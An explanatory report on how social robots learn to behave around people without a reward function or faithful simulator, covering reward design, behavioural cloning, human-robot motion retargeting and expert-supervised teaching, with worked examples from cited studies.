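# How robots learn to behave around people when there is no reward function and no faithful simulator

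## Why robots that deal with people lack both a reward and a simulator

A social robot has a body, works among people and communicates with them. It might tutor, coach, greet people, give directions, or just move down a corridor without alarming anyone. Machines have learned many other skills by trial and error, repeating a task in a computer simulation and keeping whatever scores well. This method requires a score and a simulation, but nobody can confidently write down a score for social behaviour, and no simulation faithfully reproduces how people react. Researchers have therefore had to look for other ways to teach robots how to behave.

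An eight-year-old is sorting numbers into prime and not prime on a touchscreen, with a small humanoid robot facing her. She touches 37 and stops for six seconds. The robot can give a hint, encourage her, or keep quiet. She may be dividing by seven in her head, in which case a hint would spoil it, or she may be lost. *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, 2015) used a very similar setup in a British primary school, with a hand-written rule for when the robot should help. Once a child had made no move for six seconds, the robot had a 25% chance of sliding a number to the middle of the screen and suggesting it. It drew again every two seconds until the child or the robot made a move, so a child who sat still would wait about twelve seconds on average.

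The *state* is what the robot can detect about the situation (the numbers already sorted, the seconds since the last move, the direction of the child's head). The *actions* are giving a hint, giving encouragement and staying silent. A *policy* is the rule a robot uses to choose an action in each situation. It can be learned or written, and the six-second rule is a simple written policy. A *reward function* is a formula that scores each outcome or action, and *reinforcement learning* means learning a policy by trying actions and keeping those that bring more reward. A *simulator* is a computer model of the world in which a robot can practise. In this report, that world includes people.

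Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, give the standard formal version. A learning problem has five ingredients: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, the reward function, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much later rewards count. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

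r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the next step, r₂ the reward after the step that follows, and so on. An engineer who builds the tutor can list states and actions and pick a γ. The reward function is missing. So are the probabilities, because here they describe what an eight-year-old does after a hint, and a simulator would have to supply them.

### The missing reward

In social robotics, as Akalin and Loutfi put it, "the goal is not that clear", whereas in Atari games the goal is a higher score and in Go it is a win.

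Designers do write reward functions for robots that move among people, and a recent example gives an idea of what a formula can capture. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) trains a robot to move through crowds. Its main reward term gives 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an object. For social comfort, there is a deduction whenever the robot comes within 20 centimetres of someone. This is at most 0.025 per quarter-second step, so a robot that nearly brushes against a person for a full second loses at most a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal. Passing a stranger at 25 centimetres brings no deduction. The other terms concern progress and sharp turning, so the robot can also walk between two people in conversation without penalty if it stays more than 20 centimetres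 from both.

Designers can always add terms to the reward. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, lists penalties for moving against the flow of pedestrians and for crossing the space in which people are interacting. But each term covers only the case its designer thought of, and the designer must then weight the terms. In *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one term rewards a companion robot for getting closer to its user and another rewards smooth movement. The two compete directly, so the designer has to decide how much jerkiness to accept for a little more closeness.

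Adding terms to a reward formula doesn't help when it is unclear what the formula should measure. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a 28-centimetre robot beside the floor maps of a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters. A learning algorithm chose whether the robot spoke slowly, normally or fast, and concisely or in detail, favouring those of the six combinations that had succeeded more often. The researchers ran the algorithm with three definitions of success: the visitor rated the encounter 6 or 7 out of 7, the conversation ended in a farewell or thanks, or visitor and robot each spoke at least twice.

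The robot learned a different speaking style for each definition of success. When success meant a good rating, normal speed worked best. When it meant a proper ending, normal speed with concise answers worked best, while detailed answers at slow or fast speed produced no proper ending in 17 tries. Every other style managed at least a third. When success meant a longer exchange, fast, detailed speech did best, with 70 successes in 117 encounters. The order among the leading styles is uncertain, and the visitors differed between conditions because the researchers ran them on two floors at different times, but it is still hard to read the result as noise. The researchers also had to choose which ratings counted as success. Because visitors score robots generously, Song and colleagues counted a 5 as a failure. Two of the six styles did worse at keeping a conversation going when bystanders were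 near, although the researchers tested many such combinations and had little data for some.

In tutoring, the result that matters also comes late. A teacher gives a hint to help the child manage alone next week, and no sensor can measure that when the robot gives the hint. Akalin and Loutfi report that designers of turn-based interactions commonly set the discount factor γ between 0.7 and 0.95. Suppose a tutor makes a decision every ten seconds for twenty minutes, and the only reward comes from a test at the end. With γ = 0.95, the test reward is multiplied by 0.95¹²⁰ for the first decision, which leaves about 0.2% of its value. Setting γ to 1 removes the discount, but a single score for 120 decisions still doesn't show which hints were useful.

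Test scores may not improve at all. *Empathic Robot for Group Learning* (2019), a field study over several sessions, found no learning gains with an empathic robot tutor, though the children had no other instruction. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), children who taught a robot spent significantly more time on each round than children who practised alone. Their immediate gains were not significantly larger, but the study reports a benefit in retention. A reward based on an immediate test would have given the robot little to learn from, while one based on time spent would have risen at once.

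Time, attention and smiles are therefore tempting substitutes for a reward. *Are you still with me?* (2020) argues for using engagement, roughly how far a person is involved in the interaction, because it is associated with better learning, people can easily recognise it by watching, and a system could adjust the robot to maximise a continuous estimate of it. The paper also acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition of engagement. *A Social Robot That Looks For Productive Engagement* (Dillenbourg, Bruno and Nasir, 2021) asks whether maximising learning really requires maximising engagement, and *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (2024), a survey, finds that feeling good about a robot and learning from it don't always go together. Engagement time is also easy to increase. Akalin and Loutfi describe a shopping-mall robot that people spent longer with once it could make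 small talk as well as give directions. They may have enjoyed the conversation, but the extra time isn't evidence that anyone found the right shop sooner.

A designer also cannot simply reward friendliness. Kennedy and colleagues compared two versions of their prime-number tutor. The social one looked back at the child, used her name, varied its phrases and gave more practice where she was weak. The asocial one avoided her gaze and waved at the wrong moments. Only the children with the asocial robot showed a significant learning gain. But the groups had just 11 and 12 children, and a significant gain in only one group does not establish a difference between the two, so the result is a warning, not a general rule. Two years later, Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017) found that children learned more of a new subject from a robot that personalised its behaviour. Kennedy (2017), in *The Impact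 of Robot Tutor Social Behaviour on Children*, concluded that more social behaviour tends to help, but that adding social cues is not enough if they do not fit together.

A good reward function may still be possible. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers non-experts a formal procedure for writing one. They break the task into basic objectives, find measurable outcomes that capture them, and fit the weights by asking which behaviours people prefer. The procedure ensures that the reward function agrees with a given ranking of behaviours. It therefore needs people who can supply the ranking and outcomes that a robot can measure, and both are in doubt in the touchscreen scene.

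### A simulated body without a simulated partner

A physics simulator can reproduce the tutor's arms, motors and cameras, because the same mechanical laws govern them in every classroom. It can predict where the robot's hand will be half a second after a command, but not whether the child, seeing the hand move, will look up, laugh, give up on 37 or start guessing to please the robot. Those reactions depend on her mood, what the robot did five minutes earlier and who else is watching. Akalin and Loutfi note that simulating them requires a predictive model of how people interact and the social norms they follow. Assuming such a model exists is nearly the same as assuming the problem is already solved. A programmer can write a simulated child with simple reactions, but the robot will then learn to tutor that simulated child, including whatever the programmer got wrong about her.

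### Practising on real people

Without a suitable simulator, the robot could practise on actual children. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tutor has 20 actions, can tell 50 situations apart, and needs ten tries of each action in each situation to judge it. That makes 20 × 50 × 10 = 10,000 tries, or about 28 hours at one every ten seconds. Sessions with Kennedy and colleagues' social robot averaged about 17 minutes, so the practice would take roughly a hundred children at one session each. If three of the 20 actions suit any given situation, the robot would take an unsuitable action with a child 8,500 times.

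Ten tries are too few. For an action that succeeds half the time, the rate observed over ten tries has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which is too large to tell 50% from 60%. Song and colleagues gave their algorithm about 480 encounters for each definition of success, an average of 80 per action, and it did not have to distinguish between situations. Under the rating measure, the leading style still changed between the halfway point and the end. Real tasks can also be much larger than the invented one. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019), the tutor had 655 possible actions and 210 continuous inputs. With 655 actions instead of 20, the 28 hours calculated above would become about 910.

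Better algorithms waste fewer trials because they drop actions that fail early, as the mall robot's did after eight or nine tries, and can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. But an algorithm that starts with no outside knowledge can discover a bad action only by trying it. Unlike a game program, a robot can't restart after a mistake, because the person remembers it, so the damage may be permanent. Senft and colleagues argue that when a person loses trust in a robot, the interaction breaks down and often does not recover.

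From this they draw three requirements for any robot that learns to deal with people. Its behaviour must be acceptable from the first moment of learning, meaning socially and physically safe, if not always the best choice. It must learn quickly, because every data point takes up somebody's time. And people who are not roboticists must be able to teach it within their ordinary routines, since the person who knows what to do is usually a *domain expert* such as a teacher or therapist. Plain trial and error is neither safe nor fast enough. The requirements do not define good behaviour, so a robot could meet all three while learning a poor teacher's habits.

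Most of the studies that Akalin and Loutfi reviewed in 2020 taught a robot a single task with a small set of actions. The review covered only robots with bodies and studies with human users. One robot learned when to wait, look at a person, wave or offer its hand, with a reward of 1 for a completed handshake and −0.1 for a failed one. Its training used 14 days of interaction data. Another robot, with six actions to choose from, took two hours to learn how best to interrupt a person who was reading. In most of the studies people supplied the reward in some form, but people give less feedback as they tire, and more praise than blame. Researchers had paid little attention to safety during learning, because experiments generally took place in laboratories with a researcher ready to step in. The review concluded that, despite steady progress, the field was "still a long way" from versatile robots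 that learn several skills from untrained users.

Song and colleagues have since had a robot learn live in a shopping mall, but its learning still covered only six actions, all of which the researchers had tried beforehand and judged safe. A pretrained language model supplied the words, and the robot learned from its visitors only how fast to speak and at what length.

### Six answers

Researchers have found six ways to work around the missing reward and simulator. The most direct is to copy skilled people using *demonstrations*, which are recorded examples of a person doing the job or making the robot do it. A domain expert can instead teach the robot on the job and stop a bad action before it affects anyone. Robots can also learn from people's judgements, such as ratings, corrections and *preference comparisons*, in which someone says which of two behaviours is better. Other researchers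 try to infer the reward from what people do, including *implicit feedback*, which means reactions not meant as teaching, such as a smile or a step back. Some build simulated people and try to make them good enough for robots to practise on. A robot can also start from a large pretrained model, which has already learned a lot about human behaviour from text and images.

These answers differ on who decides what good behaviour is: the expert, the designer, the end user who interacts with the robot, or the many unnamed people whose writing was used to pretrain a model. They also differ on how much a robot may learn on live people, who bear the consequences of its mistakes.

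## Copying people who already do it well

An experienced teacher knows whether to speak when a child stops at 37. She probably can't turn that judgement into a formula, but she uses it all day, and a camera can record her. In imitation learning, engineers record what skilled people do and train a robot to predict what they would do next. This method needs no reward function, because the demonstrator's choice counts as the right answer, and no simulated child, because the recordings show real children. The training uses stored data, so nobody has to deal with the robot's early mistakes.

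Demonstrations also carry far more information than rewards do. Song and colleagues' shopping-mall robot found out only whether each encounter had succeeded, while a demonstrator shows a robot what to do at every moment. Christen, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Human-Robot Interaction via Operator Imitation*, used 37 minutes of recordings to train a Disney Research robot to follow a person around and act out moods. Their model runs at 50 readings a second, and at that rate 37 minutes contain about 111,000 examples of a situation paired with the operator's response, although neighbouring examples are nearly identical.

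### Predicting the demonstrator

*Behavioural cloning* treats imitation as an ordinary prediction task. The recordings supply N pairs, each made up of a situation sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the demonstrator took in it. The policy π_θ is a function with adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, and it gives every possible action a probability in each situation. Training looks for the θ that minimises

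−(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

A term in this sum is small if the policy gave a high probability to what the demonstrator did, and large if that probability was close to zero. Suppose a teacher faced the same six-second pause 100 times, and stayed silent 60 times, gave a hint 30 times and encouraged the child 10 times. The sum is lowest when the policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whether or not any child learned anything.

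Steering commands are numbers, such as joystick positions, so the simplest loss is the squared distance between the predicted number and the recorded one. The average of the recorded actions minimises this loss, but it can be dangerous. If an operator steers left around a person half the time and right the other half, the average course runs straight into the person. Recent systems therefore tend to use models that can pick one of several plausible actions.

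### How small errors compound

A cloned policy can do very well on recordings its developers kept back for testing and still do badly in use, where the robot's own actions, rather than the demonstrator's, determine which situation comes next. A good operator never lets the robot drift to within a hand's width of someone's knees, so the recordings contain no example of how to get out of that position. If the robot ends up there, it has no example to follow and may make things worse.

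Let ε be the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator at any one step while it is still in situations like those the demonstrator visited, and let T be the number of steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the chance of never departing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one departure is about 63%.

How much a slip costs depends on what follows it. If the robot recovers at once, the expected number of wrong steps is εT, which is 1 in this example. In the worst case, the first slip takes the robot into unfamiliar territory and every later step is wrong as well. Step t is then wrong whenever a slip has happened by step t, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, and this is never more than εt. Adding up over all the steps gives

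Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

so the bound on the cost grows with the square of the length. For 100 steps the bound is 50.5 and the exact sum is about 37 wrong steps, where a robot that recovers would make 1. For 10 steps the exact sum is 0.53 and for 20 steps 1.97, so doubling the length almost quadruples the cost. Ross and Bagnell proved a general version in 2010, in which the extra cost of a cloned policy over its demonstrator can grow with εT².

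The robot's mistakes may do less damage than in the worst case, because people can help correct them. If the robot gets too close, a person can step back to a distance that the recordings cover. But someone who has lost trust in the robot may not do this. An expert can supply the missing examples by correcting the robot while it acts, which is the basis of teaching on the job. Without those corrections, designers have to limit the damage in other ways, mostly by keeping interactions short and leaving balance and safety limits to a separate controller.

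### Copying a robot's operator

Recordings of a robot's operator have a great practical advantage, which is that the robot can already carry out the recorded commands. The Disney robot is a two-legged character 66 centimetres tall, with a movable neck, antennas and eyes that light up. An operator steers it with a handheld controller, and an existing motion controller turns the commands into joint movements. Christen and colleagues trained their model to imitate the operator's commands rather than the joint movements. The model therefore only has to learn what the operator did with the sticks and buttons, while the motion controller still provides the robot's balance, style of movement and safety limits.

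To collect the data, one expert operator drove the robot around a motion-capture studio with two people, one after the other. Cameras tracked markers on the robot and on the person's hat. The operator acted out a default behaviour and four moods, for six to eight minutes each. By default, the robot followed the person and retreated when the person walked towards it. A shy robot approached carefully and looked at the ground, and an angry one shook its head and walked away.

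The model receives the last 15 frames of the person's position relative to the robot, together with the operator's recent commands, and predicts the next 25 frames of commands, or about half a second. A gamepad produces two kinds of signal, and the model handles each differently. For the ten continuous signals, such as stick positions, it uses a *diffusion model*, which learns to recover data from noise. During training, the researchers take a recorded command sequence x₀ and mix it with random noise n:

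x_k = √ᾱ_k · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · n

Here ᾱ_k falls from near 1 to near 0 as k rises, so at large k the sequence is almost all noise. The network takes the noisy sequence and the situation as input and is trained to recover x₀. In use, it starts from pure noise and refines it in eight steps into a sequence the operator might have produced. Different starting noise leads to different sequences, so the robot can go left or right instead of averaging the two.

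For the buttons, the model uses a classifier that chooses between doing nothing and triggering one of up to eight preset animations, such as a dance or a jump. A second classifier chooses between walking and standing. Operators seldom press a button, so a classifier that never pressed one would be right nearly all the time. The researchers therefore gave button presses more weight in training.

In simulation, a version of the network without diffusion kept almost the same distance from the person, but it faced an average of 58 degrees away from them, compared with 44 degrees for the full model, and its commands were nearly twice as jerky. Without the operator's past commands as input, the robot followed just as closely, but its commands were six times as jerky. These tests show little more than that the parts of the model work as intended. The simulated person replayed a recorded walk and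 could not react to the robot, and the measures rest on the assumption that a good robot faces people and stays close to them.

In the most important test, 20 people each had four half-minute encounters with the real robot, two with the operator in control and two with the model, in random order. After each encounter, they guessed which had been in control. The operator held the controller throughout and pretended to steer during the model's encounters. Participants guessed correctly in 55% of the operator's encounters and 54% of the model's, where chance would give 50%.

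A rate of 54.5% is close to chance, but about 80 guesses are too few to show whether people can tell the difference. The standard error is √(0.545 × 0.455 / 80), or 5.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 44% to 65%. The result is compatible with people being unable to tell the difference, and also with their guessing right almost two times in three. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take nearly 400 guesses. The calculation also treats the guesses as independent, although each participant made four. Three participants with more experience of robots did find ways to tell. They noticed, for example, that when someone left the area the cameras covered, the model began to follow again only once that person was back inside.

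Participants also spent a minute with each of the four moods and then named it from the list. They were right 68% to 74% of the time. These figures are rough, since each mood had only about 20 answers, but all are far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some participants mistook the angry robot's shaking for excitement, and others mistook the happy robot's sprint towards them for a charge. A robot that copied the operator perfectly would still be misread in these ways, because the ambiguity comes from how people interpret the movements.

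Participants rated the encounters 4.9 out of 5 for enjoyment, but each gave a single rating covering both the encounters in which the operator drove the robot and those in which the model did, so the score is weak evidence about the model. All the participants worked for the organisation that ran the study, though not on the project. The robot relied on the motion-capture studio to locate people, and the researchers switched its moods by hand. The experiment therefore supports only the narrow claim that a model trained on 37 minutes of data is hard to tell from the operator when the robot follows someone around for half a minute. Because the model produces gamepad commands, Christen and colleagues could also connect it to a humanoid robot with the same controls, and that robot followed people without new training. They showed this on video but did not measure it.

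Many laboratories already have recordings of this kind. In a *Wizard-of-Oz* study, a hidden operator, the wizard, controls a robot that the person interacting with it may believe is autonomous. Researchers often discard the wizard's data. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026) reports that robots that learned from a wizard's earlier sessions with children have succeeded in engaging children in play. But the paper's own experiment shows that such recordings reflect the equipment as well as the operator's habits.

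Five novice wizards, all with experience as performers, held 75 five-minute conversations with 25 users about ethical dilemmas through Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Each user had three conversations, and the wizard used a different interface for each. In the most restricted, the wizard saw video, read an automatic transcript of the user's speech, and answered mainly by pressing buttons for prepared sentences. The second added live sound. The third was a virtual-reality headset that let the wizard look around from the robot's position and speak freely, while the robot copied the wizard's facial expressions.

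| Interface | Robot's pause before answering | Changes of speaker in which the robot interrupted | User's speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, transcript, buttons | 6.7 s | 18% | 93 s |
| The same with live sound | 2.7 s | 14% | 106 s |
| Headset, own voice and face | 2.3 s | 6% | 123 s |

A robot cloned from demonstrations recorded with the first interface would learn to wait nearly seven seconds before answering and to interrupt people in about one exchange in six. The wizards didn't choose to do either. They were waiting for a transcript, and two reported feeling rude when they interrupted someone by accident. Behavioural cloning can't distinguish the wizards' decisions from delays caused by the interface, because both appear in the data as what the demonstrator did.

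Users preferred the headset version on nearly every measure, and Miniota and colleagues recommend this type of interface for collecting data. Their comparison doesn't show which feature helped, because the headset changed what the wizards perceived, what they could say and whose voice the robot used. Live sound alone accounted for most of the shorter pauses.

A richer interface also creates a new difficulty for cloning, because the wizard may respond to cues the robot can't detect. A wizard in a headset might respond to a tremor in someone's voice, for example, and the response would appear in the robot's data with no visible cause. In 2016, Sequeira and colleagues limited what their wizards could perceive while collecting data for a robot tutor. When a wizard perceives only what the robot will, the robot's sensors can detect the cues behind the wizard's responses. But the wizard also performs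 worse, so the interface's designer has to choose between better behaviour and behaviour that is easier to copy.

### Copying people with one another

Robot operators are scarce and mostly work in laboratories, whereas people deal with one another everywhere. In an early study that used such everyday interaction as training data, *Data-Driven HRI* (2016), Phoebe Liu, Dylan Glas, Takayuki Kanda and Hiroshi Ishiguro recorded people playing customers and shopkeepers in a mock camera shop. Sensors tracked where everyone stood, and a speech recogniser transcribed what they said. Software grouped similar sentences and movements into a limited set of typical actions. A simple statistical classifier then learned which shopkeeper action tended to follow each customer behaviour, and a robot took the shopkeeper's place. The robot chose the right behaviour more often than the speech recogniser got the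 words right, probably because a garbled question from someone standing in front of a particular camera still leaves few sensible answers.

A robot can say a shopkeeper's sentence and stand where the shopkeeper stood without having a similar body, but a handshake or a hug is harder to transfer. The usual method, called *retargeting*, adjusts the robot's joints frame by frame until its pose resembles the person's. *Learning Whole-Body Human-Humanoid Interaction from Human-Human Demonstrations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this fails for movements in which two people touch. If a humanoid 1.3 metres tall copies the arm angle of a taller person reaching for a hand, its own hand misses.

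To fix this, they preserve the distances between the two bodies as well as the pose. The software measures every distance between a set of points on one body and a set on the other, such as wrists, elbows and heads, and penalises departures from the original distances in the robot's version of the scene. It may also move the human partner's arms slightly. The researchers counted a contact in each frame where hands were within 35 centimetres of each other, and combined missed and false contacts into one score between 0 and 1. Their method scored 0.84, against 0.69 for matching joint positions alone and 0.50 for an earlier learned method.

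*Social Humanoid* (Maluleke, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system built on the same idea, from recordings of people to a robot that shakes hands. The researchers converted five motion-capture collections of people interacting into 260 hours of material in which a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 joints, replaces one of the people. They converted every clip twice, so that the robot took each person's role once. About 85% of the hours came from a single collection.

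The conversion has two passes. In the first, the software replaces one person with the robot and looks for the joint angles that best keep the local shape of the person's pose, scaled to the robot's height, while also minimising

Σ λⱼ (rⱼ − dⱼ)²

where j runs over both wrists and both elbows, dⱼ is the distance from the original person's joint to the partner's corresponding joint, rⱼ is the same distance for the robot, and the weight λⱼ is twice as large for wrists as for elbows. Further terms keep the motion smooth and the feet from sliding. The partner now has a problem, because in a hug their arms would close above the shoulders of a much shorter robot. Shrinking the partner would fix this, but the robot would then learn to deal with tiny people. The second pass therefore leaves the partner's size alone and changes the pose, lowering the arms and, where there is a lot of contact, bending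 the back and knees. In one collection, the average error in the distance between the robot's wrists and the partner's fell from 1.4 centimetres with the best earlier method to 0.5.

Next, the system describes human and robot motion using the same 512 motion fragments, each about an eighth of a second long. One network encodes the human motion and another encodes the robot motion. Without further constraints, the two networks never assigned the same fragment to matching human and robot poses. With two added training terms that pull their descriptions together, they did so 78% of the time. The model that chooses the robot's response can then work with movements that mean the same on either body.

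That model is again a diffusion model. It uses recent fragments of both partners' movement to predict what the robot should do next and what the person will do next. During training, each partner's future receives its own amount of noise, so the model learns to fill in either from the other. If the camera briefly loses sight of the person, the robot can continue using its prediction of their movement. A separate NVIDIA controller, trained to track whole-body movements, turns the robot's predicted movement into motor commands. A camera on a tripod watches the person, and most of the computing happens away from the robot. The median delay from camera image to movement is 308 milliseconds in the fastest setting.

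Maluleke and colleagues tested six interactions on the real robot with four participants, running 30 trials per interaction. A trial counted as a success if the robot reacted appropriately and finished the interaction without falling or needing an operator to step in. Handshakes, waves, hugs, bends and linked arms succeeded in all 30 trials, and high-fives in 27. Thirty successes in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, but this is a strong result for a humanoid in close contact with people.

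The researchers point out that this result is about how well the robot carries out the movements. They did not ask whether its timing felt natural or the hug was welcome, and they found that a robot without facial expressions or eye contact is hard to read and makes encounters awkward. The robot also does not control how hard it presses. Their computer tests compare its movements with the converted recordings, which is a natural way to measure copying but would count a different, equally polite response as an error.

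The good record is also partly due to the tripod. In *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (Shibata, Amaya and colleagues, 2026), the same model of robot relied on its own sensors and succeeded in 31 of 50 trials. Hugs and pats on the back each worked in 8 of 10 trials, and handshakes, high-fives and linked arms each worked in 5 of 10. During a hug, the partner's chest fills the robot's view. In simulated handshakes, a policy that used standard pose-estimation software with the robot's own camera put its hand in the right place 8% of the time, compared with 79% for the researchers' own method. The two robots' real-world scores are not directly comparable, because the teams counted success differently and Shibata and colleagues trained a separate policy for each interaction.

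Their method also relies less on pure copying. First, a pretrained vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, confirms who touches whom in the recordings, where and when. A policy with full information about the partner then learns by reinforcement learning in a physics simulator, where a simulated partner replays the recorded movements and the policy is rewarded for reproducing the contacts. Finally, a second policy, which receives only what the robot's sensors would show, learns by behavioural cloning to predict the first policy's actions. The demonstrations therefore supply a reward as well as examples to copy, but the reward measures only whether the robot touches the right place at the right time, so a robot could earn it by giving someone an unwanted hug.

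The second policy learned poorly from cloning alone. Also training it to predict the partner's movements raised the share of handshake contacts it reproduced from 64% to 82% and the share of hug contacts from 20% to 35%, but did not improve high-fives. Having to work out what the person is doing seems to help the robot, even when its task is to copy another policy's response.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy on their converted recordings. It succeeded in 75.4% of simulated trials, including every hug but only 61% of handshakes and 41% of high-fives. Plain behavioural cloning scored zero in the same comparison. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a low-level controller to keep the robot stable, so the result supports pairing a learned policy with such a controller and isn't evidence against imitation. They then ran the policy on a real robot, without reporting success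 rates. A person still had to decide when the robot should hug or shake hands, and told it which to do with a typed command.

All three projects share a weakness that more hours of recording will not remove. The partner in the data was interacting with another person, and software later lowered the partner's arms to fit the robot. People may approach a metal humanoid more slowly, keep their faces out of the way or pull back sooner, and recordings of two people do not capture those reactions.

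### Copying people who steer robots through crowds

When an operator steers a robot through a crowd, the recording shows how people react to the robot itself. This makes steering data especially useful for *social navigation*, which means moving among people safely and in a way they find acceptable. The operator can also demonstrate behavior that a designer would struggle to put into a reward. For example, an operator will go around two people who are talking, whereas the crowd robot's reward formula gave it no reason to do so.

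*Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) tests how far copying can go without trial and error. The researchers recorded more than 11 hours of driving on a busy university campus, trained a policy entirely on the recordings and then let it drive. Plain behavioural cloning did poorly. Changing the network and the training procedure, with the same data, cut collisions per metre to a sixth and tripled the success rate. Poor results from behavioural cloning therefore don't prove that there were too few demonstrations, since a better learner may get much more out of them. However, a sixfold reduction from a weak starting point does not by itself make a robot safe enough for a crowd.

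The team tested the policy in simulation and on a real robot, and also took it to a public food court. The food-court runs show that the policy can cope with a place outside its training data, but they don't measure how well. Recordings of pedestrians without a robot are much easier to get, and researchers mostly use them to build simulated crowds.

Driving through crowds suits imitation in other ways too. The robot chooses only a speed and a direction, meets each person for a few seconds, and can often stop when it is unsure. A tutor, by contrast, has hundreds of possible actions, and staying silent at the wrong moment is a mistake. Compounding errors also matter less in a crowd, because a new passer-by arrives every few seconds with no memory of the robot's last swerve.

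### What the recording leaves out

The main objection to copying is that people act on things the recording does not contain. Let s stand for what the robot can detect and u for everything else the expert took into account, such as what happened in last week's lesson or a look on the child's face. The expert's policy depends on both, but the robot sees only s. The best that behavioural cloning can do is to learn the average

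π_clone(a | s) = Σ P(u | s) · π_expert(a | s, u)

where the sum runs over the possible values of u. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the children who pause at 37 are calculating and 40% are lost, and that a teacher can always tell. She keeps quiet with the first group and gives the second a hint. A robot that cannot tell learns to keep quiet 60% of the time, at random. It agrees with the teacher in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pauses, barely better than tossing a coin. Yet it gives exactly as many hints as she does. Someone who compared their totals, or watched one short session, might well take the copy for the original. This is a reason for caution about the Disney result as well, because half a minute of being followed gives the operator little occasion to use judgement.

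Recordings can also miss rare events. Something that happens once in ten hours has about a 6% chance of appearing in 37 minutes of recording. A 260-hour collection would have about 26 examples if it sampled ordinary life, but motion-capture performers follow instructions, and a performer asked to hug someone rarely changes their mind halfway. Shibata and colleagues leave to future work what the robot should do if a partner pulls away during contact, which is perhaps when a hugging robot most needs to behave well.

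Those who favour imitation can reply that every other method is also limited by what the robot can perceive. No reward function will help a robot see that a child is lost, and a designer who writes a formula usually leaves out more than a teacher who shows what she does. Many of the gaps are also practical. Christen and colleagues want to add facial expressions and full-body poses to their data, and to record more people. Shibata and colleagues' partner prediction shows that a policy can recover some hidden information from what it observes. For rare events, engineers can add written rules to the copied behaviour. Maluleke and colleagues' handshaking robot stands still until a dedicated operator engages it, and returns to standing if two successive predictions differ by more than about 40 degrees or if that operator judges its behaviour unsafe.

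The reply is convincing when a sensor could have picked up the missing information. It is weaker when the expert's reasons exist only in their head, because another camera won't record what a teacher remembers about a child. The written rules can stop a dangerous movement such as a lurch, but they don't cover tact, such as waiting long enough before giving a hint. The operator who supervises the handshakes is doing by hand part of what the robot was supposed to learn by copying.

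## Teaching the robot on the job under an expert's control

The operator who stands by during a handshake can show the robot what to do when it is about to get something wrong, which the recordings don't show. If somebody has to watch the robot anyway, each intervention can double as a training example. Emmanuel Senft, Séverin Lemaignan, Tony Belpaeme, Katie Winkle and several colleagues have built a line of research on this idea. They want a domain expert to teach the robot during real encounters with the people it will serve, and to be able to block an action before it happens.

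*LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021) argues for teaching robots live partly because experts can't put much of what they know into words. It cites earlier work with therapists, whose choices depended so heavily on the individual client that it was hard to extract clear rules from them. During a session, a therapist can react to a real patient instead of proposing rules for an imagined one in a meeting room, and the robot she is operating can record her reactions. Live teaching also lets her see what the robot has learned so far, whereas an operator whose recordings go to an engineer may never find out. She can decide which examples the robot still needs and when it is ready to work alone, and she can start teaching again if circumstances change.

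Teaching the robot this way takes an expert's time, so the approach is worthwhile only if the robot needs less of that time as it learns. The evidence on this has been disappointing.

### Correcting the robot where it goes wrong

A cloned policy runs into problems when its own mistakes lead to situations that the demonstrator never encountered. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect the missing examples. Engineers train a first policy on demonstrations, let it act, and record the situations it encounters. An expert then states what she would have done in each one. The engineers add her answers to the earlier demonstrations, train a new policy on all the data, and repeat. After some rounds, the training data include examples of the robot's typical mistakes and how to recover from them.

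Now let ε be the chance that the policy departs from the expert in the situations that its own behaviour produces. The expected number of departures over T steps is then εT, which no longer grows with the square of T. The repeated rounds are meant to make ε small, and Ross and colleagues proved that they do so if the learning algorithm can fit the growing collection of examples well. However, every departure counts equally, whether it is a badly timed nod or a remark that makes a child cry.

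*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) credits DAgger with helping to turn robot teaching from a one-off recording into an exchange between teacher and robot. The original form of DAgger suits social robots badly, because the robot has to act on its mistake before the expert can correct it, and the expert has to label one situation after another without being in control of any of them. In human-gated versions, the expert watches the robot, takes over when she sees trouble coming and hands control back afterwards. Only the stretches in which she was in control become new examples. This works well for a vehicle drifting out of its lane, because she can steer it back. But an expert teaching a robot tutor has to step in before it speaks, because she can't take back a hint it has already given.

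### Suggestions that the teacher can cancel

Senft and colleagues solved this with a method called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), in which the robot shows its next action on the teacher's tablet before carrying it out. At first the robot has no examples and does nothing by itself, so the teacher operates it as a wizard would. Each action she selects becomes an example. Once there are a few, an algorithm compares them with the current situation twice a second and suggests an action on the tablet when it finds a good enough match.

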